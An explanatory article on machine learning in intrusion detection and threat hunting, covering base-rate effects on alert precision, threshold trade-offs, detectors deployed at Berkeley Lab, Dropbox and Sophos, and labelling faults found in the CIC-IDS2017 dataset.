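# Machine learning in intrusion detection and threat hunting: where it helps, how it fails, and why analysts must understand it

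## How learned detectors work and why rare attacks make most alerts false

Intrusion detection means watching computers and networks for signs that someone has broken in, is trying to, or is abusing access they already have. In larger organisations this is usually the job of a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for attacks and decides what to do about alerts. The team works from telemetry, the record of events such as network connections, logins, running programs and emails, in which attacks leave traces. Machines produce telemetry far faster than people can read it, so software reads it first and raises alerts to flag events, or groups of events, that may deserve attention. People write some of the rules behind those alerts by hand. A learned detector gets its rules by fitting a model to data.

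A learned detector can be very good at telling attacks from ordinary activity and still produce alerts that are nearly all false, because attacks are rare. The same is true of detectors that are not learned.

### From an event to a response

A break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research computing centre at the University of Illinois, shows how events lead to a response. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the break-in from the centre's logs and incident report. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker connected to a database server through an account that had no password, and two minutes later downloaded three files onto the server. Both steps produced events, but neither raised an alert. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a guide to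 handling attacks from the US standards institute NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, harmful or not.

A rule in the centre's network monitor raised an alert at 03:44, after the server contacted 250 outside machines on the same port within five seconds. By 07:11 the server had set off 1,100 alerts, most of them for attempts to log in to web services elsewhere.

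Those alerts were among 17,839 that arrived that day. Somebody had to triage them, deciding whether to close each one as harmless or escalate it for investigation. In many SOCs, junior analysts review alerts first and pass the worrying ones to more senior colleagues. NIST advises prioritising incidents by risk factors, such as how important the affected machine is and how far the attacker has got, rather than by order of arrival. At NCSA, an analyst recognised the break-in at 07:11, almost three and a half hours after the first alert, and cut the server off. An outside vendor confirmed around 08:10 that one of the files was malicious, and by evening the SOC had closed outside access to the database service on certain servers. The team got a forensic copy of the server only on 23 December.

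Between December 2020 and July 2022, a blocking system automatically handled 44.9% of the centre's network alerts. That still left about 13,764 alerts a day for a team of nine.

Yang and colleagues point out that the break-in would have been hard to detect if the attacker had kept quiet after the download. Threat hunters search telemetry for intrusions that no alert has revealed, usually starting from a hypothesis. In this case, the hypothesis might have been that some internal database accepts logins from the internet without a password. The hunter would look through the connection logs for outside addresses that had reached the database port, then check what those servers did next. A learned model can help by ranking machines by how oddly they behave, and whatever the hunter finds can become a new detection rule. Network alerts failed to reveal four of the 11 successful attacks on NCSA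 between 2018 and 2022. Account owners, or other people and tools, found those four.

### Signatures, anomaly detectors and classifiers

Researchers have divided detectors into signature detectors and anomaly detectors since the 1980s, as Axelsson recounts in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Supervised classifiers are a third type. All three can reduce an event to features (measurable properties), compute a score from them, and raise an alert if the score passes a threshold.

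A signature is a rule that a person writes to describe a known kind of attack. For scanning, the feature could be the number of different machines that one computer contacts on the same port within five seconds. The score is that count, and the rule's writer might set the threshold at 100. The NCSA server's count of 250 would exceed it. Anything that contacts so many machines is a scanner by definition, so *The Base Rate Fallacy Revisited*, an undated blog post about detection in company networks, treats a scan rule like this as a detector without false alarms. But a SOC is looking for attackers, and many scanners belong to the organisation. At NCSA, the centre's own security scans produced 194,518 alerts. Each was a benign trigger, an alert that correctly matches its rule but describes activity the organisation accepts.

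Signatures miss attacks that nobody has described yet. Writing them more broadly helps, but *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of detection rules in SOCs, found that rules matching a generalised characteristic of malicious behaviour significantly increased analysts' workload.

An anomaly detector fits a model of normal activity and flags whatever departs from it, so it needs no examples of attacks. A simple one can be built from figures reported by Yang and colleagues. Over four-hour windows, machines at NCSA averaged 0.14 alerts each, with a standard deviation of 12.65. The feature is the number of alerts in a window, the score is the number of standard deviations above the average, and the threshold is three. The detector then flags any machine with more than about 38 alerts in a window. The database server, with 1,100, scores about 87.

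This score is less decisive than it looks. The standard deviation is 90 times the average, so most machines had no alerts while a few had enormous numbers, and the textbook odds for "three standard deviations" do not apply to data this lopsided. The score also measures only how unusual something is. Broken logging can flood a window with alerts just as an attacker can, and logging failures at NCSA accounted for about 2.55 million alerts. Axelsson also mentions that an attacker may gradually teach the detector to accept the attack as normal.

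A supervised classifier learns from events that people have already labelled malicious or harmless. A toy model for web addresses might start at −4, add 2 if the address has a bare number where the site's name should be, add 1.5 if it contains the word "login", and add 0.1 for every digit. An address with both signs and 12 digits totals 0.7. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns this into a score of about 0.67, which raises an alert at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. Training finds weights that give the labelled malicious addresses high scores and the harmless ones low scores. Real systems have many more weights. *The Base Rate Fallacy Revisited* describes a deep neural network for the same task that caught about 99% of malicious addresses at a threshold where it also flagged 10% of harmless ones. These classifiers depend on their labels and do best on attacks that resemble those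 in the training data.

A large language model can read an alert together with the surrounding logs, earlier cases and written threat reports, then return a verdict (malicious or benign) with reasons in prose. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) presents such systems as a way to catch attacks that signatures miss and to reduce the false alarms that anomaly detectors raise.

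### Why precision collapses when attacks are rare

Axelsson's main argument starts from a small imaginary site with a few tens of workstations and a million log records a day. He supposes two attempted intrusions a day, each touching ten records. That makes 20 malicious records in a million. The share of all examined events that are in fact malicious is the base rate, here 2 in 100,000. Now add a detector that catches 70% of the malicious records and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 of the harmless ones. On an average day the records fall into four groups:

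| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious (20)** | 14 true positives | 6 false negatives |
| **Harmless (999,980)** | about 10 false positives | about 999,970 true negatives |

Recall is the share of malicious events that the detector flags, which in this table is 14 of 20, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags, here 10 of 999,980, or about 1 in 100,000. Precision is the share of flagged events that are malicious, here 14 of 24, or about 58%. An analyst looking at an alert wants to know the precision, because it is the chance that the alert is real.

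Recall and the false positive rate each stay within one row, so making attacks rarer does not change them. Precision runs down a column and mixes the two rows, which means that it depends on how many events each row holds. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate. The chance that an event is malicious and flagged is *b* × *r*. The chance that it is harmless and flagged is (1 − *b*) × *f*. Every flagged event is one or the other, so

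precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

This is Bayes' rule. With Axelsson's numbers, the numerator is 0.00002 × 0.7 = 0.000014. The denominator is that number plus 0.99998 × 0.00001, or about 0.000024 in total, so the answer is again about 58%.

The formula also shows that reducing false positives can improve precision more than raising recall. Raising recall from 0.7 to 1 increases precision only from 58% to about two-thirds. If the false positive rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2% even with perfect recall. For at least half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate can be no larger than about the base rate times the recall. Axelsson compares the problem to a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher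 because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson's traffic figures are hypothetical, and he calls the underlying probabilities subjective. Less generous assumptions give worse results. Suppose an organisation has 10 million events a day, of which 20 are malicious, and its detector has a false positive rate of 0.1%. That rate would look excellent in most evaluations, but it produces about 10,000 false alarms a day. Even if the detector catches all 20 malicious events, precision is 20 in 10,020, or 0.2%. At ten minutes an alert, reading a day's alerts would take about 1,670 hours, which would fill an eight-hour shift for more than 200 analysts. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a detector that never raised an alert would be right about 99.9998% of events.

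*The Base Rate Fallacy Revisited* runs the same calculation for its web-address classifier. With one malicious event in a million, 99% recall and a 10% false positive rate, about one alert in 100,000 is real. The false positive rate has to fall to improve this precision, because even perfect recall would raise precision by only about 1% of its current value. The post is therefore mistaken to suggest that recall above 0.999999 is needed to make up for such a small base rate.

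False alerts remain numerous in recent work. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) reports a classifier that reached about 98.8% recall on a public benchmark, with a false positive rate of about 2.0% against 5.5% for an older method. The paper calculates that this would cut false alerts from about 2,750 an hour to about 1,000 on a network with 50,000 connections an hour. That is still far more than a SOC could read. If one connection in 10,000 were malicious, about one alert in 200 would be real. Benchmark rates also may not hold on a live network. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), a review of one branch of this research, warns against assuming that they will, and drift, the change over time in the data or in what the data imply, can alter the rates after training.

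Real alerts at NCSA roughly match what the arithmetic predicts, though they came from rules written by a person rather than a learned model. Of 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, Yang and colleagues linked 1,114, or about 0.01%, to successful attacks. At least 27% recorded failed attacks, 49% were benign triggers, and the researchers could not explain the remaining 24%. Precision was therefore about 0.01% if only successful attacks count as malicious, and at least 27% if failed attacks count too. Anyone who quotes a detector's precision has made this choice, sometimes without noticing, and analysts who complain of false alarms may mean benign triggers.

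### What moving the threshold buys and costs

Raising the threshold removes false alarms and misses more attacks. Lowering it does the reverse. The table shows the exchange for the organisation with 10 million events and 20 malicious ones a day, using invented figures for a single detector:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Attack events caught | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
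| Low | 95% | 1% | 19 | 100,000 | 0.02% |
| Medium | 80% | 0.1% | 16 | 10,000 | 0.16% |
| High | 50% | 0.001% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Very high | 30% | 0.0001% | 6 | 10 | 38% |

Raising the threshold from medium to high loses six of the 16 detections and removes 9,900 false alarms. Most teams could read 110 alerts a day, but none could read 10,000 properly, so the high threshold may well find more attacks in practice despite its lower recall. But it misses half the malicious events, and whether this is acceptable depends on what else would catch them. The detector has several chances to catch an intrusion that leaves ten events, but only one chance if the intrusion leaves a single event.

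Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Neither axis reflects the base rate, so a detector can have a high AUROC and very poor precision. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this for detectors that try to spot when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. With attacks at 2% of cases, a far higher rate than any in Axelsson's example, and a threshold aimed at 80% recall, its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. With attacks at 0.1% of cases, the calculated precision is 0.004.

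The right threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security alerts, weights recall nine times as heavily as precision, on the grounds that a missed attack lets the intruder stay, while a false alarm wastes an analyst's time but does no direct harm. This seems right when false alarms are few. But when they make up nearly all the alerts, they can also cause missed attacks. Axelsson expected an operator in that position to learn to ignore every alarm, including the real ones.

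The benchmark's score also doesn't reflect this problem, because it replaces precision with the share of harmless alerts that the agent dismisses, which the base rate does not affect. By the benchmark's estimate, experienced analysts recognise 85 to 90% of real attacks and dismiss 70 to 80% of false alarms, which gives them a respectable score of 0.86. If analysts with those rates received the 20 attack events and 10,000 false alarms from the earlier example, they would escalate 17 or 18 of the attack events and 2,000 to 3,000 of the false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred escalations would be real.

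### Grouping events, combining detectors and ranking alerts

The calculation does not rule out useful detection, because it assumes that a detector judges events one at a time and that a person reads every alert. A SOC can change both, which changes the base rate of attacks among the cases an analyst has to judge. Axelsson admitted that he had avoided the question of how much data a detector should examine before reaching a decision.

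Suppose the 10 million daily events come from 5,000 machines, and the 20 malicious ones come from intrusions on two of them. The base rate per machine is then 2 in 5,000, which is 200 times the rate per event. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless machines each day would raise about five false alarms a day, and its precision could reach two in seven. But it would have to judge each machine as a whole. If it instead flagged every machine with at least one flagged event, a false positive rate of 0.1% per event would set off alarms on about 86% of harmless machines every day, assuming 2,000 events per machine and independent errors.

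Grouping alerts gives analysts less to read, but it also discards information that investigators need to work out which machines an attacker reached. The monitor at NCSA merges many scans by one attacker into a single alert and leaves out the list of machines scanned. To recover the victims, Yang and colleagues had to match alerts against connection logs, which the centre can keep for only two years. Matching expanded the 14.4 million alerts to 49.5 million and raised the number of known victim addresses from about 18,000 to about 69,000.

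When detectors run in sequence, each one multiplies the odds that a flagged event is an attack. By Bayes' rule, the multiplier is the detector's recall divided by its false positive rate. In the example of 10 million events, the odds start at 1 to 500,000. A detector with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% multiplies them by 1,000, to 1 to 500. If a second detector checks only the flagged events and keeps 90% of the attacks and 1% of the false alarms, it multiplies the odds by another 90. That leaves 18 real alerts and about 100 false ones for the day, a precision of 15%. *The Base Rate Fallacy Revisited* proposes a second stage of this sort that uses additional context about each alert.

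The 1% is the weak point because the second detector has to achieve it on harmless events that the first one wrongly flagged, and these tend to look most like attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, the detector with the AUROC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases but 38.7% of difficult ones. With attacks at 2% of cases, its precision was 0.117 when the harmless cases were all ordinary and 0.039 when they were all difficult. Teams should therefore test a second stage on the first stage's false alarms.

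Roelofs et al. (2024) combined weak signals from the alerts of a company with more than 50,000 employees, and their model found all 592 attacks with only two false positives, a precision of 99.7%. This result comes from a single company, and the model's input was alerts that other tools had already raised. The base rate of attacks in that input therefore differed from the rate in raw telemetry, and the model could not detect an attack that set off none of those tools.

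Ranking keeps every alert but changes the order in which people read them. If a team has time for only 50 of 10,000 alerts a day, the precision of the top 50 matters much more than the precision of the full set. Yang and colleagues tried a simple score. They ranked alert types by how common they were, gave rarer types more points, and added up the points for each distinct type a machine triggered in a day. A machine with an uncommon mixture of alerts scores high even if it has few of them. All three successful attacks they could test stood out from the great majority of machines. This is encouraging, but three is a small number, and the researchers already knew where the attacks were.

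## Three deployments where learned detection helped

Learned detection has helped most where its designers asked a narrow question, answered it with the organisation's own records, and produced no more alerts than analysts had time to read. An email detector at a national laboratory and a login detector at Dropbox fit this description, and a system that closes alerts at the security company Sophos fits it less closely. In the published results, only the Sophos system ran live. Researchers tested the other two on stored records, so they count as deployments only in a loose sense.

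### Stolen passwords at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory

A credential spearphishing email targets particular people and persuades them to click a link and type their password into a fake page. In *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017) searched for such emails in almost four years of mail at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research centre. The 370 million emails included fewer than ten known attacks, and even a false positive rate of 0.1% would have produced 370,000 false alarms.

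Flagging unfamiliar senders would have failed too. About 40% of sender names appeared on exactly one email, and flagging every new name that did not become a regular correspondent would have raised more than 1.1 million alerts. Even among names with at least 100 emails, 52% appeared with more than one address, often because people also write from personal accounts or share a name with someone else.

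The researchers built their detector around what the attacker has to achieve. The email must win the recipient's trust, and the recipient must then visit a site that the attacker controls. The detector therefore ignores an email until somebody clicks a link in it, which leaves about two million emails. For each click it computes four numbers. Two describe the site: how often employees had visited it before, and how long before the email arrived they first did so. A site that exists for one attack should score low on both. The other two describe the sender, and they depend on the disguise:

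| Disguise | What the detector counts |
|---|---|
| A familiar name with a different address | Earlier days on which the name used this address; weeks in which the name sent mail every weekday |
| An invented identity, such as an IT helpdesk | Earlier days on which the name sent mail; earlier days on which the address did |
| A colleague's hijacked account | Employees who have logged in from the city where the sender's session began; the sender's own earlier logins from there |

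Low counts are suspicious, with one exception. A name that sends mail every weekday is more familiar to recipients, and so more worth imitating.

The researchers then ranked the clicks with a method they call directed anomaly scoring. A click's score is the number of other clicks that are no more suspicious than it is on any feature. Here is an invented example with two features:

| Clicked email | Earlier visits to the site | Earlier days with this name and address | Score |
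|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 900 | 300 | 0 |

Email C comes from an address as new as A's, but it links to a site that employees visit all the time, so it scores zero. Standard anomaly detectors tend to flag events like C because one unusual feature is enough. Some also flagged employees who lived far from the lab and had logged in from home many times, because no colleague lived nearby. With ten alerts a day, the three standard methods tested found three or four of the 19 attack campaigns, while directed scoring found 17. The best standard method needed 91 alerts a day to match that.

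Very little of this is learning in the usual sense. Nobody trained a classifier, because there were too few known attacks to train one on. The counts and the ranking come from the data, but experts chose the features, decided whether high or low values of each were suspicious, and required an attack to look suspicious on all of them.

The security team chose the budget of ten alerts a day, on top of the few hundred it already handled. Every night, the detector ranks the past month's clicks and keeps the 300 most suspicious, divided among the three disguises. A new click raises an alert if it is at least as suspicious as at least one saved click for the same disguise. The detector can therefore respond immediately, but it occasionally raises more than ten alerts in a day. On 100 randomly chosen days, the median was seven alerts.

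Precision was still very low. At seven alerts a day, the test period of 1,232 days would produce about 8,600 alerts for 17 campaigns, or about one campaign per 500 alerts. The detector was still practical because analysts could dismiss false alarms quickly. They could discard over 98% of alerts in about two seconds each by reading the subject, sender and link, and they spent about 30 seconds on each of the rest. That comes to about 13 minutes for a month's 300 alerts, which is consistent with the lab's report of under 15 minutes. However, the analysts were working through a large batch, and alerts that interrupt other work would probably take longer.

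The recall of 17 out of 19 needs more caution. Seven of the 19 campaigns, including an exercise by an outside security firm, came from the lab's incident database, and the detector found six of those seven. Staff found the other 12 by reading 15,521 alerts from earlier versions of the same detector. The total therefore omits any attack that no version flagged and no employee reported. Still, two of the 12 campaigns found through alerts had stolen an employee's password without the lab knowing, which is good evidence that the detector improved the lab's ability to find attacks.

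One of the two campaigns that the detector missed did steal a password. The attacker had put the fake page on Dropbox, which gave it a reputable address and an encrypted connection that the lab's network monitor could not read, because the lab had chosen not to decrypt such traffic. Encryption has since become normal on the web, so a detector like this would now need data from employees' computers, or at least the names of the encrypted sites they visit.

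### Intruders moving between machines at Dropbox

An intruder who takes over one employee's laptop often needs to log in to other machines to reach anything valuable. Security teams call this lateral movement. Grant Ho, who led the Berkeley study, also led the study *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021), which describes a lateral movement detector of the same name and tests it on 15 months of logins between machines at Dropbox, the file storage company.

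The raw data held 784 million successful logins, but most were by-products of printing, logging and automatic file copying. Filtering left about 3.5 million. Part of this filtering relied on the security team, which reviewed about 30 automated routes that together accounted for more than 16 million logins.

Rarity alone was again a poor sign of an attack. Flagging every login along a route with no recent history would have produced over 24,000 alerts, because people go on call, return from long holidays and occasionally use services outside their normal work. Hopper instead looks for logins where someone has switched to another person's credentials and reached a machine that the owner of the first laptop could not access, as an intruder is likely to do.

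A login record lists an account and two machines, but not the person who logged in. Hopper infers who it was by tracing earlier logins. Suppose somebody uses Bob's account to log in from server Y to server Z. Hopper collects every login to Y from the previous 24 hours, the longest session Dropbox allowed, then repeats the search for the machines where those logins began. If the only path leads back to Alice's laptop, and the login to Y used her account, whoever was using her laptop must have switched to Bob's credentials. If Bob had also logged in to Y in that period, either of them could have made the login to Z, so Hopper marks the path as unclear.

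For a clear switch, Hopper applies a plain rule. It raises an alert if the path includes a machine that Alice has not used in the past 30 days, a rough substitute for knowing what she is allowed to use. For an unclear path that includes such a machine, it computes an anomaly score from three counts:

- the number of past days on which anyone made the rarest login before the switch
- the same number for the rarest login from the switch onwards
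- the number of past days on which any path connected the first machine to the last

For each of the three counts, Hopper calculates the share of past paths that were more ordinary, then multiplies the shares. A path rarer than 99%, 98% and 95% of past paths scores 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.92. A path rarer than 99% on two counts but only 50% on the third scores 0.49. Multiplying gives the highest scores to paths that look unusual in every respect, much as directed scoring does at Berkeley. Hopper also gives less weight to past logins that could have belonged to many paths, since only one of those paths happened.

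The researchers set a budget of five alerts a day for unclear paths and no budget for the rule that detects clear switches. Hopper found 309 of 327 attacks, or 94.5%, and raised 3,560 false alarms over 396 days, about nine a day. If each took ten minutes to check, one analyst would spend an hour and a half a day on them. An earlier anomaly detector raised nearly eight times as many false alarms to find the same number of attacks.

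The written rule found 138 of the attacks and the anomaly score found 171. Even the score depends on expert modelling, since Hopper calculates it only for paths that fit the researchers' description of an attack. Hopper learns how often people use each route.

Many of the errors came from missing or incorrect information about the organisation. About 41.5% of the rule's false alarms, or some 920, came from administrators setting up laptops at a remote office that the filters did not cover. In nine of the 18 missed attacks, the logs had the wrong type or owner for a machine, and Hopper would have caught all nine with the correct information.

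Unlike the false alarm rate, the detection rate depends mostly on simulated attacks, which makes it weaker evidence. Dropbox knew of no real lateral movement on its network, so the researchers who designed Hopper also wrote simulations for 326 of the 327 attacks. They assumed that attackers collect new credentials as they go, which is exactly the behavior Hopper searches for. The simulations were still demanding in some ways, since 205 of them restricted the attacker to stealthier routes or credentials. The remaining attack is better evidence. Dropbox's red team, professionals who imitate intruders, carried it out with no instruction except to move by logging in, and the researchers finished designing Hopper before they looked at the data. Hopper detected this attack, but a single attack is too few to establish whether the detection rate against real intruders would be 95% or 60%.

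An intruder could also avoid switching credentials. At a company where ordinary employees can reach almost everything, the first stolen password may be enough. Ho and colleagues say such a company would gain more from tightening its permissions than from any detector.

### Closing alerts at Sophos

Sophos runs a SOC for many client organisations, and its analysts either add an alert to an investigation or close it. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a model that predicts which an analyst would do with each alert raised by other tools. If the model gives an alert a low enough chance of investigation, the system closes it before an analyst sees it.

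AACT relies mainly on analysts' recent decisions. For each alert, it calculates how often they investigated alerts of the same category over the past one, seven and 30 days, both for that client and across all clients. It does the same for the users, machines and other entities named in the alert. It also uses the time since the client's last alert of this kind and the stage of an attack at which the reported behaviour usually occurs. A gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, turns these features into a score.

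If analysts start investigating an account whose alerts they usually close, the account's investigation rate rises and later alerts about it score higher. The rate updates within five minutes, without retraining the model. A model that had memorised the account's name as harmless would take longer to correct.

AACT relies more on learning than the Berkeley or Dropbox detectors do, since its training data include 161,886 investigated alerts. But much of the useful information is already in the features that people designed. A baseline that Turcotte and colleagues tested, which ranked alerts only by how often analysts had investigated that category in the past 30 days, worked reasonably well. On a public set of alerts from simulated networks, a similar baseline missed 12.4% of malicious alerts and AACT missed 9.0%, while both removed about 95% of the queue.

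Sophos reports that over six months AACT processed about 3.1 million live alerts and closed 61% of them, with a false negative rate of 1.36%. To measure that rate, the SOC had human analysts review a sample, drawn from every category, of the alerts that AACT would have closed. The sample also supplied new training data, but Sophos left out alerts that AACT had closed by itself so that the model would not learn from its own decisions.

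Analysts investigated about 13% of the alerts in the study's dataset. If the share was similar among the live alerts, about 417,000 deserved investigation, and at a rate of 1.36%, AACT wrongly closed roughly 5,700 of them. Sophos puts this at less than one a week for each client. In all but two cases, the underlying events also set off other alerts, so a wrongly closed alert was rarely the only trace of them.

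The larger problem is that an alert counts as wrongly closed if an analyst would have investigated it, so 1.36% measures disagreement with analysts. The rate of missed attacks could be higher or lower. If analysts habitually close alerts about a certain remote access tool, AACT will learn to close them too, including those triggered by an intruder using the tool. Analysts who check a sample of these alerts will probably close them again, and the dashboard will record a success. Testing for this would require evidence from outside the triage process, such as red team exercises or incidents that clients found themselves.

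Nobody outside Sophos appears to have measured AACT's live performance. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes language-model agents for the same job, includes AACT among systems that meaningfully reduce workload. It also warns that purely statistical triage can fail on unfamiliar patterns and needs a large, well-maintained history of decisions. The paper is promoting an alternative, but the warning fits AACT, whose main input is how similar alerts were treated in the past. For example, AACT gives an investigation rate of zero to any alert category that is new to a client, so it has to rely on its other features to identify an important alert.

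*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies and found that only a small subset had tested a system in production or in the field. In one of these, a 2023 study led by Ban, the system reduced false positives by 53% on a company's logs, but the study did not follow it over time. The Sophos figures are therefore unusually good evidence that analysts can read much less, but much weaker evidence about how many intrusions they miss as a result.

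Sophos also departs from the pattern at Berkeley and Dropbox. Its system, AACT, handles about 4,000 categories of alert rather than one narrow attack, but it predicts only whether this analyst team would investigate. Its threshold is based on the rate of mistakes the user will accept, so the number of alerts left over is not fixed. Over six months, 39% of 3.1 million alerts were left, or about 1.2 million. A fixed budget would instead guarantee the workload and let the number of missed attacks vary.

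Context from the organisation matters in all three systems. *CT0* (2026) tested a learned ranker on the same public alerts that Turcotte and colleagues used, but gave it only the alert signatures and coarse counts. With time to review a quarter of the alert groups, an analyst following its ranking would have reached 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks. Picking groups at random would have reached about 25%, and putting the most frequent alerts first would have reached 42.4%. The set-up differs too much from AACT's for a direct comparison, but the result shows that a learned ranking can be worse than random selection when the model has no information about how an organisation normally behaves or what its analysts have decided.

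Because these detectors are narrow, an organisation needs many of them. The Berkeley detector does not detect malicious attachments, and Hopper cannot detect an intruder who moves between machines by exploiting a software flaw that leaves no login record. One detector that produces ten alerts a day adds little work for a team that already handles a few hundred, but thirty of them would add 300 alerts a day and roughly double the team's work.

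### How a ranked list helps a threat hunter

An alert budget sets how far down the ranking automatic alerts go, but a hunter can read further. Suppose a hunter's hypothesis is that somebody has stolen an administrator's credentials and is using them to reach a domain controller, one of the servers that manage an organisation's logins. To test this, the hunter keeps only the login paths that end at a domain controller and contain a possible switch to an administrator's account. There may still be thousands, so the hunter sorts them by anomaly score and starts at the top, asking each administrator whether they made the login and checking what happened on the server afterwards.

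Dropbox's red team carried out almost exactly this attack. Hopper ranked the attack's path first for that day and 45th for the month. A hunter working from the monthly ranking would have had to read 45 paths to find it, or fewer if filtering by destination had moved it up. Of the 180 attacks with unclear paths, more than 66% ranked first on their day.

The ranking also helps with attacks that fall just short of an alert. Hopper missed nine of those 180 attacks with five alerts a day, but would have found them all with 11. A team could keep to five alerts a day and have a hunter read the next few paths on each day's list once a month, or only after hearing that an intruder is using stolen administrator accounts.

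At Berkeley, the search through old mail worked much like a hunt. The researchers assumed some spearphishing had gone unreported, ranked years of clicked links, and had staff review the most suspicious ones. The lab learned about the two stolen passwords this way. A hunter can also treat each of the three disguises as a separate hypothesis. For example, a hunter who suspects a colleague's account has been hijacked can use the ranking built on login cities and ignore the others.

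A rarity score is less useful when a hunter's hypothesis is that the intruder behaves normally. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) makes this criticism of tools that rank alerts by event frequency and similar statistics, because intruders often use legitimate system commands that administrators run every day. Similarly, in each of the nine attacks that Hopper's score missed, every login followed a route that the legitimate user had taken on at least three earlier days. A hunter looking for such an intruder should sort by another measure, such as the destination's sensitivity, and should not stop looking because an anomaly score is low.

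## Why near-perfect scores on the CIC-IDS2017 dataset did not carry over

The detectors at Berkeley, Dropbox and Sophos used records from the organisations they monitored. Outside researchers can rarely get such records because network traffic reveals private information, so many train and test detectors on public datasets. One of the most widely used is CIC-IDS2017, which the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity at the University of New Brunswick recorded in July 2017. Models often score 98% or 99% on it. Such a score shows that a model can separate one week of scripted attacks from the same week's simulated office work, but it is weak evidence that the model would find an intruder on a working network. Auditors later found that part of the score came from models recognising faults in the data.

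### A week of scripted attacks

In *Toward Generating a New Intrusion Detection Dataset and Intrusion Traffic Characterization*, Sharafaldin, Habibi Lashkari and Ghorbani (2018) describe building CIC-IDS2017 after finding 11 earlier public datasets outdated or unreliable. They set up a small network of three servers and ten PCs behind a firewall, and a separate network of four attacking machines. Software imitated 25 users, with nobody working at the PCs. It followed statistical models of the users' web browsing, file transfers, remote logins and email, including packet sizes and request timing.

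Recording ran from 9 a.m. on Monday 3 July to 5 p.m. on Friday. Monday's traffic was all harmless. From Tuesday, the researchers ran publicly available attack tools or their own scripts on a timetable published on the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* page. For example, password guessing against a file-transfer service lasted from 9:20 to 10:20 on Tuesday, and SQL injection, which inserts database commands into a web form, lasted two minutes on Thursday.

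A program called CICFlowMeter then grouped the packets into flows. A flow is the traffic between two machines that uses the same addresses, ports and protocol within a certain period. For each flow, the program calculated about 80 features, such as its duration, the number of packets and the average gap between them. The researchers labelled the flows by timetable, so any flow between an attacker and a victim during the slot for password guessing counted as password guessing, whatever it contained.

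This produced about 2.8 million flows, roughly 20% of them labeled as attacks. Sharafaldin and colleagues tried seven learning methods on the flows. A random forest, in which many decision trees vote on each flow, reached a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97 in 74 seconds.

### What the audits found

For *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) read CICFlowMeter's source code and found that it closed flows too early. Most of the traffic used TCP, a protocol in which each side sends a packet marked FIN when it has finished transmitting. The connection ends once both have done so. CICFlowMeter closed the flow at the first FIN, so the remaining packets, usually two, became a second flow with the same label. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset, about 730,000 flows, and contained nothing that would identify an attack.

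Many flows labelled as attacks carried no data from the attacker, although every attack in the dataset except port scanning needs to send some over an established connection. Botnet software on the infected PCs tried to contact its controller and was refused two times out of three. Some denial-of-service attacks had already brought the web server down, so later connections to it failed. Engelen and colleagues relabelled these flows as "attempted" attacks. The relabelling and the repair of the fragments together changed more than 20% of the original data.

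They then trained a random forest on each version, holding back a quarter of the flows for testing and counting attempted attacks as harmless:

| Attack | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | Recall, original | Recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 1,956 | 738 | 45% | 99% |
| Password guessing on a website | 1,507 | 151 | 85% | 91% |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 11% | 67% |
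| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 7% | 0% |
| Slowhttptest (denial of service) | 5,499 | 1,742 | 99% | 99% |

Overall accuracy was 99% on both the original and corrected versions of the dataset. The original model missed more than half of the botnet flows, but there were so few of them that this lowered its accuracy by less than 0.04 percentage points. The figures for cross-site scripting and SQL injection mean little in either version. For example, the corrected test set had only three SQL injection flows, and the model missed all three.

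Fixing the data raised most of these scores, which were already suspiciously high. Part of the gain came from cleaner examples, and part from an easier test, because the flows that had confused the model no longer counted as attacks. Relabeling those flows is reasonable for a detector that processes one flow at a time and cannot identify a refused connection as botnet traffic. An analyst would still want to know about the refused connections, because a PC that keeps trying to reach a botnet controller is infected whether or not the controller responds.

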